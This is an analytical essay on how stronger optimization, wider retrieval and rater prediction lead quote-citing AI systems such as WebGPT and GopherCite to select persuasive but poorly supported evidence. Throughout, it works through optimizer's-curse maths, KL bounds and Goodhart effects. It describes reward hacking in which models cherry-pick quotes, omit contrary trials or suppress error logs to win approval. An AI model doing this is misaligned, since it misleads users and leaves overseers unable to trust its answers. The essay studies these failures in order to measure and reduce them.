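# How stronger optimization, wider retrieval and prediction of raters increase selection for persuasive evidence

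## Why rewarding approved answers can reward persuasive evidence

Some AI systems answer questions by searching for sources and basing their answers on passages they quote. Developers often train these systems by having people compare pairs of answers, then making the system more likely to produce the kind people prefer. Quotes make the comparison easier because a person can check a claim against a passage without researching the subject. But a system can also win approval, whether or not its answer is right, by quoting passages that make the answer look good and leaving out those that count against it.

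Suppose someone asks whether a herbal supplement improves memory. One small trial found an improvement, but four larger trials later failed to reproduce it. An answer of "yes", with an accurate quote from the small trial, will look well supported to anyone who doesn't know about the larger ones. If people approve of that answer, training that rewards approval can teach a system to give it, even if nobody designed the system to do so.

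### How such a system learns from approval

The *policy* is the model that searches, picks quotes and writes the answer, and its *evidence pool* is the set of passages it can choose from. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes a policy built at OpenAI by giving the language model GPT-3 a text-only web browser. At each step, the policy can run a Bing search, follow a link, scroll or quote an extract from the page. When it stops browsing, it writes an answer using only the question and its saved quotes. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a simpler system built at DeepMind. GopherCite forwards the user's question to Google Search, reads the top results and attaches a single quote to its answer.

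A *rater* then judges the answer together with its evidence. WebGPT's raters were paid contractors, usually with a university degree, who spent about ten minutes comparing each pair of answers. Nakano and colleagues collected around 21,500 comparisons. People can't feasibly judge every answer a policy writes during training, so the team used most of the comparisons to train a *reward model* to predict which answers raters would prefer. This second model reads a question and an answer with its references, then outputs a single number, the *approval score* (S). When one answer scores one point higher than another, the model predicts that raters will prefer it about 73% of the time.

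Developers push S up in two main ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the policy writes n answers to the same question and the system keeps the highest-scoring one; WebGPT used n of 4, 16 and 64. Reinforcement learning gradually changes the policy itself to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting policy. They measure this distance as *KL divergence*, in units called nats, where zero means that both policies give every answer the same probability. Nakano and colleagues stopped the reinforcement learning of their largest model at about 12 nats. *Optimization strength* means how hard either method pushes S up, whether measured in samples, training steps or nats.

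In some pipelines, an AI judge replaces the human annotators. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the training target in that case as a compressed version of another model's approximation of human values.

### Two gaps between the score and the truth

The score of an answer has three parts:

S = V + P + E

*Verifiable support* (V) is how strongly an expert with access to all the relevant evidence would say it supports the answer. *Persuasive error* (P) is the amount by which the rater's approval differs from V because of how the policy chose or presented the evidence. *Reward-model error* (E) is the reward model's error in predicting the rater's approval. The rater's approval is therefore V + P, and E is zero when raters score the answers themselves.

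The equation is only bookkeeping, but it keeps apart two errors that look the same in the score and need different remedies. With invented marks out of ten, the supplement question might come out like this:

| Answer | V | P | E | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes", quoting the small trial | 2 | +5 | +1 | 8 |
| "Probably not", quoting the small trial and the four failures | 8 | −2 | 0 | 6 |

P is negative for "probably not" because the rater finds mixed evidence less satisfying than they should. The reward model picks "yes", 8 to 6. Suppose the developers then ask raters to score both answers directly, with each rater seeing only one. (A rater who saw both would learn of the failed trials from the more balanced answer.) They find that the reward model overrated "yes" by a point. After they correct it, "yes" still wins, 7 to 6. More ratings of the same kind won't help, because the people rating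 "yes" still don't know about the four failed trials.

Fresh ratings expose E but leave P unchanged. E needs monitoring because, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains, a reward model that predicts well on the answers it learned from may predict badly on the different answers that an optimized policy produces. The usual check is to compare its predictions with human judgments, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends using held-out ones. Nakano and colleagues trained a separate validation reward model on comparisons they had held back. It predicted human preference well up to n = 64, though they expected it to overestimate that preference at some larger n. Such a model checks agreement with raters, so it will not account for the failed trials if the raters are missing them.

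Two WebGPT raters agreed about which answer was better only 73% of the time. Averaging over more ratings reduces this kind of random disagreement, but it does not remove P, because P pushes raters in the same direction.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) proved a version of this in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their model, the policy sees everything that happens, while the rater sees only certain observations, forms a belief about what happened, and prefers whichever course of events seems better under that belief. When the events fully determine the observations, ordinary training on preferences produces a policy that maximizes how good things look to the rater, even with infinitely many comparisons. Their example is an assistant that installs software and can suppress error messages. If the rater is optimistic enough about a log without errors, hiding the errors becomes the best policy.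 A failed replication that never reaches the rater works like a suppressed error. Lang and colleagues divide the discrepancy into overestimation and underestimation, which correspond to positive and negative P.

They also describe a case where the discrepancy vanishes, when the rater knows exactly which policy is at work and reasons perfectly about its surroundings. They rightly call that case unrealistic, but a rater can partly approximate it. Someone who knows that a system tends to quote the one favourable trial can mark its answers down accordingly, and P will be smaller for such a rater than for a trusting one.

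*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinctions for language models. It separates correctness, which experts without a time limit would establish, from the ratings of people in a hurry, and separates both from the training reward that imitates those ratings. It also describes policies that cherry-pick fragments of a text to support a wrong answer, which caused trouble even for evaluators who had the text. These distinctions are sound, but Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute the measurements in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They argue that major bugs in the training setup may account for much of the result, and they found no support for it after correcting one of the experiments. In a LessWrong post of the same title, they add that they do not question the general claim that optimizing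 for human feedback creates incentives to mislead.

Evidence can have a large P without pushy language, and even a sober, accurate quote from a real trial can have one. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), rationales written by language models changed people's ratings of how plausible an answer was, though the answer itself stayed the same. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) compared 41 techniques for writing explanations and found almost no correlation (0.04 at most) between the amount of persuasive rhetoric in the explanations and how far they misled AI judges. People may be more sensitive to tone than those judges were.

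### The warnings of 2021 and 2022

Nakano and colleagues, who built one of these systems, required references so that raters would not have to do their own research, which the team considered difficult and subjective. Raters only had to decide whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported each claim. The team thought this made feedback more accurate and less noisy, and let users follow up the sources. But they also wrote that the procedure gives models an incentive to "cherry-pick references that they expect labelers to find convincing", even when those references don't fairly reflect the evidence. They expected the problem to get worse with more capable models and with harder or more subjective questions.

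The WebGPT paper predicted selective quoting from the incentive, with little data to support it. The "early signs" it mentions are that WebGPT tends to accept the assumptions built into a question, which is a different behavior. The paper also tested how a question's slant affects the answer, but used 60 questions, which it acknowledges is too few for firm conclusions.

Menick and colleagues, whose work partly overlapped in time with WebGPT, raised a similar concern. They instructed raters to mark an answer as supported if the evidence was "sufficient to convince you that the whole answer is true", so the rating depended on whether the rater was convinced. They list misleading or cherry-picked quotations among the limitations of their method, and give the example of a study that seems convincing to a reader who does not know that several others could not replicate it. They treat contentious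 claims as a special case, in which a system presents one side of an unsettled dispute as fact. Both teams suggested debate as a possible remedy, in which a second model looks for evidence against the claim and the rater sees that evidence too.

### Why an exact quote does not settle the matter

GopherCite's quotes are always exact because the software restricts the model, while it is quoting, to strings that occur in the source document. This usefully rules out invented quotations, but an exact quote doesn't show what the next paragraph of the source contains, whether the source is reliable, or what the other documents in the pool would add. The reward model is no better able to notice omissions than the rater, because Menick and colleagues deliberately gave it only the quote that the rater sees and withheld the rest of the document.

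One test question for GopherCite was what drinking Red Bull gives you. GopherCite answered "wings" and accurately quoted a page that gives the company's slogan, and raters marked the answer as supported. The question came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out false answers. Raters judged 59.3% of GopherCite's answers to that set plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. I would not attribute the whole difference to persuasion, and neither did the researchers, because the raters' comments suggested that they knew such claims were untrue and were judging support loosely.

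The evidence pool also contributed to the problem. Hardly anyone publishes a page stating that Red Bull does not make wings grow, so there was nothing to quote in support of a true answer.

### Three conditions that might make it worse

The forecast in *WebGPT* covers several changes at once. A more capable model may come with harder training, wider search and a better grasp of what raters like, but experiments can vary these separately. None of these changes is necessarily harmful. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) treats this as an empirical question, because the real target may improve, stall or get worse when a proxy score improves. To find out which happens, researchers need an estimate of V that does not come from the raters under test. Wen and colleagues used questions about a long text, with correct answers that several readers had already settled without a time limit.

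The hypothesis about optimization strength is that P rises in the selected answers as n, training steps or KL divergence increase. Part of the reasoning is the *optimizer's curse*, the statistical tendency for the best-looking of many options to be worse than it looks. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a toy case in which the reward is 60% true acceptability and 40% a spurious score. The reward tracks acceptability across the policy's ordinary output because the answer that exploits the spurious score is rare, but strong optimization makes that answer common. With real evidence, the effect largely depends on how often convincing but badly supported answers appear among the samples. The hypothesis would be doubtful if V rose as fast as raters' approval over the range of n and KL divergence that developers use, or if the excess in S were all E and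 disappeared once raters scored the answers directly.

A larger evidence pool is more likely to contain a genuine passage that makes a wrong answer look right. Ten papers on the supplement may include no favourable trial, while the open web very likely has one, along with testimonials and a press release. But the larger pool also contains the failed replications and the debunking articles that the Red Bull question lacked. Researchers could test this hypothesis by enlarging the pool while keeping the questions and optimization strength fixed. If V rises while P stays flat or falls, the hypothesis is wrong for that kind of question.

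*Rater modeling* is the policy's ability to predict how a particular rater, or kind of rater, will react. The word "expect" in the WebGPT warning suggests something like it, though selection can favour convincing quotes without it. Best-of-64 sampling will keep a one-sided answer that raters like even if the policy wrote all 64 without predicting their reactions, because the reward model predicts which answers raters will like. The hypothesis is that a policy that can also predict raters increases P by choosing quotes whose flaws a particular rater will not think to check. A nurse and a statistician might then get different quotes for the same false claim. It would count against the hypothesis if policies that predict raters well showed no more P than policies that predict them poorly, under the same training and with the same pool. The ability could even lower P if a policy used it to work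 out which objection a rater would overlook and then quoted that objection.

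## How much persuasive error the best of n samples adds

Best-of-n sampling tends to keep answers that raters overrate, even when raters are right on average. Suppose P averages zero over all the answers a policy might write to a question, so raters overrate some and underrate others. The highest-scoring of 64 answers probably has good support, but it probably also has a positive P, because both raise its score. The size of that P depends on n and on how much V and P vary from answer to answer.

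### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) described the general problem in *The Optimizer's Curse*, a paper on decision analysis. An analyst estimates the value of several alternatives and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if the estimates are unbiased, meaning that the errors average out to zero for an alternative with a given true value, the estimate of the chosen alternative is too high on average.

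There is a short proof in *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019). Call the alternative with the highest estimate k, and the one that is truly best m. Then:

true value of k − estimate of k ≤ true value of m − estimate of m

This holds because k's estimate is at least as high as m's, and m's true value is at least as high as k's. The right-hand side averages zero because m's estimate is unbiased and which alternative is best doesn't depend on the estimates. The left-hand side therefore averages zero or less, and exactly zero only if the estimates always pick out the best alternative.

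In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three alternatives each have a true value of zero, and the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate exceeds the true value by 0.85 on average, which is the expected disappointment. With 30 alternatives, it is about 2, according to a textbook passage that appears in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

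Disappointment is smaller when the alternatives differ in true value, because estimation error is then less likely to determine which one is chosen. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixes a simulation error in the 2006 paper and shows that disappointment shrinks more slowly than first reported as these differences grow. When the true values are one standard deviation of error apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22. At two standard deviations it is still 0.21, although the best alternative is chosen 92% of the time.

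In best-of-n sampling, the alternatives are the candidate answers and P is the error in the estimate. If the sources clearly settle a question, the candidates differ a lot in V, so P rarely decides the winner. If no candidate has much better support than the others, the winner is usually the one with the most convincing quotes.

### What a rater would need to know to correct for it

Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. The analyst starts with a prior, which is what they would expect of an alternative before seeing its estimate. They combine the prior with the estimate, giving the estimate less weight the noisier it is, and choose by the result. When V and P are normal and independent, this amounts to shrinking each score toward the prior mean:

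expected V = average V + [Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(P))] × (S − average S)

Var is the variance, and the averages are over the answers the policy would write without selection. If V and P have equal variance, the fraction is one half, so a rater who sees an answer score 3 points above average should expect its V to be 1.5 points above average.

The formula does not include the number of rejected answers. Given the right prior, the same fraction works for the best of 4 and the best of 1,000, because the best of 1,000 usually has a higher score and so loses more points.

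The hard part is getting the right prior. The rater needs to know the average V and average score of such answers, and how much V and P each vary. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* points out that the guarantee fails if the assumed prior differs from the real distribution of true values. People's priors are generally too wide, which leaves some of the overestimate in place.

Statisticians can often estimate the size of the error from repeated measurements. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd et al., 2026) evaluates a shrinkage method at Meta Platforms and reports less bias than with existing methods, even when some modeling assumptions were badly wrong. Such methods take a standard error for each estimate as an input. Repeated ratings don't provide one for P, because raters share that error. To separate the variation in V from the variation in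 P, developers need expert verdicts on at least a sample of the policy's answers.

Another standard remedy is to choose with one set of estimates and evaluate the winner with a second set. This removes the bias if the errors in the two sets are independent. Two panels of raters who are unaware of the same failed trials will have related errors.

Even a perfect correction won't change which answer wins if it shrinks every score by the same fraction. It will only make the expectations more realistic. The ranking can change when P varies more for some kinds of answer than for others. Suppose V has a standard deviation of 1 for all answers, while P has a standard deviation of 1 for answers with a single quote and 0.5 for answers that quote several independent sources. A single-quote answer that scores 3 points above average has an expected V of 1.5. A several-source answer that scores 2 points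 above average has an expected V of 1.6, so it should win. A rater could therefore improve the selection by knowing which kinds of evidence are easy to slant, even if they can't tell whether a particular answer is slanted.

In *Valuing Winners*, a study of experiments that compare several treatments, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) distinguish the overestimate of the winner from *regret*, the true value lost by not choosing the best option. In their simulations, no correction was best for every purpose, and where the treatments differed, the uncorrected estimates gave the lowest average regret. So shrinking the scores may help developers judge how far to trust a winning answer without helping them find a better one.

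### The normal case, step by step

The size of the effect is easy to calculate if V and P are independent and normal across the policy's answers to one question. We set E to zero, as if raters scored every answer themselves, and measure V and P relative to their averages. Let m(n) be the expected maximum of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1).

The score is S = V + P. It is also normal, and because V and P are independent, their variances add:

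standard deviation of S = sqrt(Var(V) + Var(P))

The highest of n scores is then, on average, m(n) of these standard deviations above the mean. By the shrinkage rule, with P in place of V, the share of a high score that comes from P is on average Var(P) / (Var(V) + Var(P)). Multiplying the expected top score by this share gives:

winner's expected P = [Var(P) / sqrt(Var(V) + Var(P))] × m(n)

The winner's expected V has the same form, with Var(V) in the numerator. The table gives results for two cases, and V has a standard deviation of 1 in both.

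| n | m(n) | P and V alike, if P's standard deviation is 1 | P, if its standard deviation is 0.5 | V, if P's standard deviation is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.92 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.25 | 0.39 | 1.58 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.66 | 0.52 | 2.10 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 0.72 | 2.90 |

Persuasive error grows with n, but slowly. For large n, m(n) grows roughly as sqrt(2 log n), where log is the natural logarithm. Going from 4 samples to 1,000 takes 250 times as many answers and only about triples the winner's P. (The approximation runs high at the values of n that WebGPT used. At n = 64 it gives 2.88 instead of 2.34.)

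Verifiable support (V) also rises. If V and persuasive error (P) have equal standard deviations, they rise by the same amount at every n. If P's standard deviation is half of V's, V accounts for four fifths of the increase in the score at every n. An expert who compared the best of 64 answers with a randomly chosen one would usually find the best of 64 better supported, but would also find that raters had overrated it.

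Under these assumptions, drawing fewer samples is a poor way to control P. Going from 64 samples back to 4 in the equal case reduces P from 1.66 to 0.73, but V falls by the same amount. Keeping 64 samples and halving the standard deviation of P, perhaps by showing raters more of the sources, reduces P to 0.52 and raises V to 2.10. A judge who could see V directly would pick an answer with a V of 2.34 from the same 64, so persuasive error lowers support by about 0.7 points in the equal case and about a quarter of a point when the standard deviation of P is halved.

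A more accurate reward model also increases the winner's P. If E is independent of V and P and also has a standard deviation of 1, the best of 64 has an expected V and P of 1.35 each, because some of the selection favours the reward model's random mistakes. Removing E raises both to 1.66. Improving a reward model with more ratings should therefore lead it to pick answers that are both better supported and more persuasive.

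### When support and persuasive error are correlated

V and P are unlikely to be independent in practice. In the supplement example, leaving out the four failed trials both lowers V and raises P, which makes the correlation negative. A positive correlation could come from a policy that sometimes searches carefully and writes well, and sometimes does neither.

Let r be the correlation between V and P across the policy's answers to a question, and write sd for standard deviation. If V and P are jointly normal, the winner's expected values become:

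winner's P = sd(P) × [sd(P) + r × sd(V)] / sd(S) × m(n)

winner's V = sd(V) × [sd(V) + r × sd(P)] / sd(S) × m(n)

If V and P have correlation r, the variance of S is Var(V) + Var(P) + 2r × sd(V) × sd(P). When both standard deviations are 1 and n = 64, the winner's P and V each average 1.66 if r = 0, 2.03 if r = 0.5, and 1.17 if r = −0.5.

With unequal standard deviations, a negative correlation can cancel or reverse one of the two gains. If the standard deviations are 1 for V and 0.5 for P, and r is −0.5, the best of 64 has no excess P and its V is 2.03. If they are 0.5 for V and 1 for P, and r is −0.8, the winner's P rises by 2.10 and its V falls by 0.52. More sampling makes the second case worse, since both changes grow in proportion to m(n).

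The winner's V falls as n grows whenever r × sd(P) is below −sd(V), which can happen only if P varies more than V. Equivalently, in the jointly normal case, the winner's V rises with n if raters' scores correlate positively with verifiable support, however large P is, and falls if the correlation is negative. Developers would need to measure this correlation among answers to the *same* question, because best-of-n chooses only among those. Across a whole test set, raters might give high scores to well-supported answers simply because some questions are easier to answer than others, and still prefer the weaker of two answers to a disputed question.

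### A limit for any method of optimization

Reinforcement learning has no n, so comparing it with best-of-n sampling requires a common measure such as KL divergence. To calculate KL divergence for best-of-n, we can rank every answer the starting policy might write by its score and define u as the fraction of that policy's output that scores lower than a given answer. Under the starting policy, u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) uses this scale and treats best-of-n as a case of the winner's curse, the tendency of the highest bidder in an auction to overpay.

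An answer at rank u wins if the other n − 1 samples all rank below it. Best-of-n therefore multiplies the probability of an answer at rank u by n × u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average, over winning answers, of the logarithm of this factor, which is log n + (n − 1) × log u. The average of log u for a winner is −1/n, and so:

KL divergence of best-of-n = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula gives 0.64 nats at n = 4, 1.84 at n = 16, 3.17 at n = 64 and 5.91 at n = 1,000. It assumes that no two samples tie, so if the policy can write the same answer twice, these values are upper limits. Best-of-n sampling would need about 440,000 samples to reach the 12 nats of WebGPT's reinforcement learning.

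Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) use KL divergence to limit how much any optimized policy can gain. Their proof in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* rests on an entropy inequality, which holds for any quantity f that depends on the answer:

average of f under the new policy ≤ KL + log(average of e^f under the starting policy)

A policy can raise the average of f only by making high-f answers more likely, which moves it away from the starting policy. The second term depends on how often the starting policy gave answers with very high f.

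Aouad and colleagues apply the inequality to the reward that encodes people's preferences. They do not discuss persuasive error, so applying it to P is an extension of their argument and not one of their results. Assume that P is normal under the starting policy, and let f be t × (P − average P), where t is any positive number. For a normal P, the second term is then t² × Var(P) / 2. Dividing both sides by t gives:

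gain in P ≤ KL/t + t × Var(P)/2

This holds for every positive t, so the tightest limit comes from the t that makes the right-hand side smallest, which is sqrt(2 KL) / sd(P). Substituting it gives:

gain in P ≤ sd(P) × sqrt(2 KL)

At n = 64 the limit is 2.52 standard deviations of P. The winner's P was 1.66 in the equal case. It would be 2.34 if V did not vary and the score depended only on P, so best-of-n can come close to the limit in the worst case. At 12 nats the limit is 4.9 standard deviations, but the actual gain may be much smaller, because some of the KL divergence can come from changes in length or layout that are unrelated to P.

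The derivation doesn't depend on the optimization method or the score, so the limit covers best-of-n, reinforcement learning and even a policy deliberately trained to maximize P. It also holds when V and P aren't independent. The limit is proportional to the standard deviation of P under the starting policy, so a change that doubles that standard deviation, such as a new search tool that brings in more one-sided sources, doubles the limit at the same KL divergence.

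Aouad and colleagues' theorem for preference rewards also limits the gain by the amount of training data. In their model, each possible answer has its own independent normal reward, and the policy learns about these rewards only from M comparisons. The gain is at most the reward's standard deviation times sqrt(2 log(1 + 2pM)), where p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once KL divergence exceeds log(1 + 2pM), moving further from the starting policy does not raise this bound. Their experiments with language models also fit this pattern. The preference reward corresponds to V + P, so more comparisons raise the bound on approval but do not, by themselves, favour V over P.

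The square-root limit on P fails if extreme values of P are much more common than in a normal distribution. The average of e^f can then be very large, and a small KL divergence may be enough to make a few very persuasive, badly supported answers common.

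## When more selection lowers the real support for an answer

If V and P are independent and normal, a larger n makes the winning answer both better supported and more overrated. But if V and P have a strong negative correlation, a larger n can make the winning answer less well supported. This can also happen, even when raters usually prefer the better of two ordinary answers, if very large persuasive errors are more common than a normal distribution allows, or if weakly supported answers vary more than well-supported ones in how convincing they look.

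### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is best known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, 2018) divides the law's effects into four kinds. All four can occur with quoted evidence.

- The *regressional* effect is the optimizer's curse. Choosing the best of 64 answers by approval favours answers that raters overrate, along with answers that deserve their approval.
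- In the *extremal* effect, a pattern that holds among ordinary answers breaks down among extreme ones. Answers whose quotes agree with each other are usually better supported than answers whose quotes conflict. But if experts dispute a question, an answer with six quotes in perfect agreement has probably left something out.
- In the *causal* effect, the policy produces a sign of quality without the quality. Careful searches tend to turn up journal articles, so answers that quote journals tend to be good. If raters reward journal quotes, the policy can add one to a careless answer and leave its support unchanged.
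- In the *adversarial* effect, someone with other aims exploits the measure. A supplement company that knows which pages search assistants like to quote can publish its one favourable trial as a short, quotable summary.

The extremal effect can make V fall as n grows, even if nobody is trying to fool the rater.

### Why a large n depends on the highest-ranked answers

Let u again be an answer's rank by score, and let Q(u) be the average V of answers at that rank. The winner's V is an average of Q, weighted by the factor n × u^(n−1) from the KL calculation:

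winner's average V = ∫ Q(u) × n × u^(n−1) du, for u from 0 to 1

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to work out when extra samples do harm. The formula depends only on the order of the scores, so stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change the result.

As n grows, the winner comes more often from the top 1% of the policy's output. This happens 4% of the time at n = 4, 15% at n = 16, 47% at n = 64, and almost always at n = 1,000. Tests of reward models usually average over ordinary answers, so a reward model could do well on them and still misjudge that top 1% badly.

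An extra sample changes the result only if it beats the best answer so far. Its benefit therefore depends mostly on whether Q is rising or falling near rank n/(n+1), which is the 98.5th percentile at n = 64. A fault that affects only the top 1 in 10,000 answers can lower the winner's average V by at most 0.6% of V's range at n = 64, but by up to 63% at n = 10,000. Gui and colleagues prove that no test on a finite pool of answers can rule out a decline at some n larger than the pool.

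They also prove that the curve of V against n has no more turning points than Q. If Q rises throughout, more samples never lower V. If Q rises and then falls, V has a single peak, and developers can stop at the first n where one more sample doesn't raise V.

Khalaf and colleagues list four possible curves for true quality as optimization gets stronger. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, fall and then rise, or rise and then fall. They call the last case reward hacking and its peak the *hacking threshold*. They state as a theorem that these four are the only possibilities for any bounded measure of quality, which is too broad. Suppose V is 1 for answers between the 50th and 90th percentiles and for the top 0.1%, and 0 otherwise. The winner's average V then rises to 0.61 at n = 3, falls to 0.05 at n = 45 and rises again to 0.63 by n = 1,000. The list is complete only if Q changes direction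 at most once.

### What an extreme score reveals about support

Gui and colleagues work out what happens at very large n when V has a maximum and the error, meaning everything in the score apart from true quality, is independent of V. Here that error can stand for P if E is set to zero.

A very high score can come from strong support plus a large error, or from weak support plus an even larger one. Which is more likely depends on how much rarer the larger error is. Suppose half of a policy's answers are well supported (V = 1) and half are not (V = 0). The table uses Gui and colleagues' formula to show the probability that an answer with a given score is well supported under three error distributions. All three have a scale of 1, and the Student's t distribution has three degrees of freedom.

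| Score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Student's t errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

When errors are normally distributed, each additional point of error reduces the tail probability by a larger factor than the last. An extreme score is therefore strong evidence of good support, and the winner's V keeps rising slowly toward its maximum. When errors follow a Laplace distribution, each additional point reduces the tail probability by the same factor. Beyond a certain score, a higher score adds no information about support, so V levels off between the policy's average and the maximum.

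Student's t is heavy-tailed, meaning the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. An error of 100 is almost as likely as an error of 99, so a score of 100 gives almost no information about support. As n grows, the winner's V returns to the prior mean, the average V of the policy's answers without selection.

When errors have heavy tails, there is therefore a best n. Fewer degrees of freedom mean heavier tails, and Gui and colleagues calculate the best n for the half-and-half example as 5 with one degree of freedom, 11 with three, and between 22 and 24 with five. Tripling the scale of the errors barely changes the best n but does change the gain from selection.

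They also ran simulations with n up to 512, using 20,000 sets of candidates for each setting. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation between score and quality from 0.5 to 0.95 increased the best n from 12 to 32 and reduced the later loss from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of quality. More accurate scoring delays and reduces the harm but doesn't remove it. With 30 degrees of freedom, quality was still rising at n = 512, although in theory it must eventually fall. If the tails are mild enough, this eventual fall doesn't matter in practice for a system that draws 64 samples.

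### Heavy tails under a KL penalty

The KL penalty in reinforcement learning may not prevent this. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the starting policy's scores are heavy-tailed, then for any average score, however high, and any KL divergence above zero, however small, some policy reaches that score within that divergence of the starting policy.

Their proof uses a policy that makes a few extreme answers slightly more common. Suppose the probability that the starting policy's answer scores above t is 1/t³. One answer in a billion then scores above 1,000. Raising the combined probability of these answers to 1% adds at least 10 points to the average score and produces a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats from the starting policy. The same 10-point gain requires only about 0.0003 nats if the policy instead gives a combined probability of 1 in 100,000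 to answers that score above a million. The divergence needed for this gain keeps shrinking as the threshold rises.

Almost all of the policy's answers stay as they were. If V itself is light-tailed, its average can't move far at such a small KL divergence, so the policy's score can be very high while its support is no better than at the start. The paper calls this *catastrophic Goodhart*. But it also shows that relaxing the penalty raises V without limit if V and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit.

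The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think an ordinary penalty would more likely let score and KL divergence grow together, which could still raise V. They worry more about developers who hold KL divergence fixed. Once scores are very high, a policy with fixed KL divergence gains more by making its rare extreme answers more extreme than by keeping its other answers good.

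The theorem doesn't apply to bounded scores. Human ratings usually have a top mark, so heavy-tailed persuasive errors are unlikely when raters score answers themselves. Selection can still go wrong, depending on which answers receive the top mark. Gui and colleagues show that, when V has only two levels, selecting the highest-ranked answers helps only if well-supported answers make up a larger share of them than of all answers.

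### When weak answers vary most

So far the error has varied equally at every level of support. Gui and colleagues also study normal errors whose spread depends on quality. As n grows, the quality of the selected answer approaches the level where errors vary most. If that level is below average, selection ends up worse than picking an answer at random.

With invented marks, suppose half of a policy's answers have a V of 8 and half have a V of 4. P averages zero in both groups, but its standard deviation is 1 for the well-supported answers and 3 for the weak ones. A rater who scores one answer from each group gives the better-supported one the higher mark 90% of the time. Best-of-n then gives these results:

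| n | Probability that the winner is well supported | Winner's average V |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 6.0 |
| 4 | 80% | 7.2 |
| 16 | 73% | 6.9 |
| 64 | 49% | 6.0 |
| 256 | 18% | 4.7 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 4.1 |

A well-supported answer needs a P of +5 to score 13, which is five standard deviations for its group. A weak answer needs +9, but that is only three standard deviations for the weak group, so it happens far more often. Selecting from four samples helps a lot, selecting from 64 is no better than taking one, and selecting from 1,000 almost always yields a weak answer.

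Gui and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated errors that were largest among poor answers. In four of six settings, quality peaked and then fell within 512 samples. The number of samples at which it peaked rose from 4 to 32 as the correlation between score and quality rose from 0.5 to 0.8. With a correlation of 0.5, the highest-scoring of 512 answers was worse than one chosen at random. Common checks can miss this problem. In one of the failing settings, the score had a rank accuracy of 0.828, which would seem good in a test on ordinary answers.

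Strong selection can also fail when raters are right on average at each level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is normally distributed and errors always average zero, with a standard deviation of 2 for answers within one standard deviation of average quality and no errors outside that range. Very strong selection then returns answers of merely average quality, because only middling answers can reach an extreme score through error.

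Weakly supported answers may vary most in how convincing they can look, though neither paper tests this hypothesis. The supplement question suggests how it could be true. "Yes" looks poor if the policy mentions the four failed trials and excellent if it leaves them out, whereas "probably not" looks reasonable either way. Omitting evidence can raise a weak answer's rating more, so that rating depends more on what the policy quotes.

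There are reasons to doubt that more selection lowers real support. Many wrong answers have nothing plausible to quote, and raters may reject nearly all of them. Ratings of well-supported answers can also vary a lot, for instance when the best evidence is a dense statistical table that some raters can't follow. But this variation mostly lowers ratings, and only the highest ratings determine which answer wins when n is large.

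To test the hypothesis, researchers would need many answers to the same question, with expert estimates of V for each. If weak answers made up a larger share of the top-rated few percent than of the whole set, more sampling would be harmful. The test would be expensive because about half of the winners at n = 64 come from the top 1% of answers, and even a few hundred answers per question would include only a handful from that group.

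### Tests on real reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They used both to score 30,000 strings of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the language model Llama 2 7B-chat. The smaller model's scores for the random strings and Starling's scores for the Llama texts looked roughly normal. Starling's scores for the random strings were ambiguous, though consistent with light tails.

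Random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched directly for strings that Starling would score highly. The best strings they found were extremely unlikely under Llama and didn't score very high. Outputting the highest-scoring string 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. In catastrophic Goodhart, by contrast, a tiny KL divergence is enough to produce a huge reward. A stronger search might find worse cases.

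Gui and colleagues measured correctness as well as scores. They used a public dataset with 32 answers to each prompt, drawn from four language models released in 2024. The prompts cover competition mathematics, graduate-level science, general knowledge, programming and following precise instructions. They scored the answers with 13 reward models, which gave 65 combinations of task and reward model. In 59 of them, the four highest-scoring answers of each 32 were correct at least as often as the average answer. In the other six, all in programming, they were correct less often.

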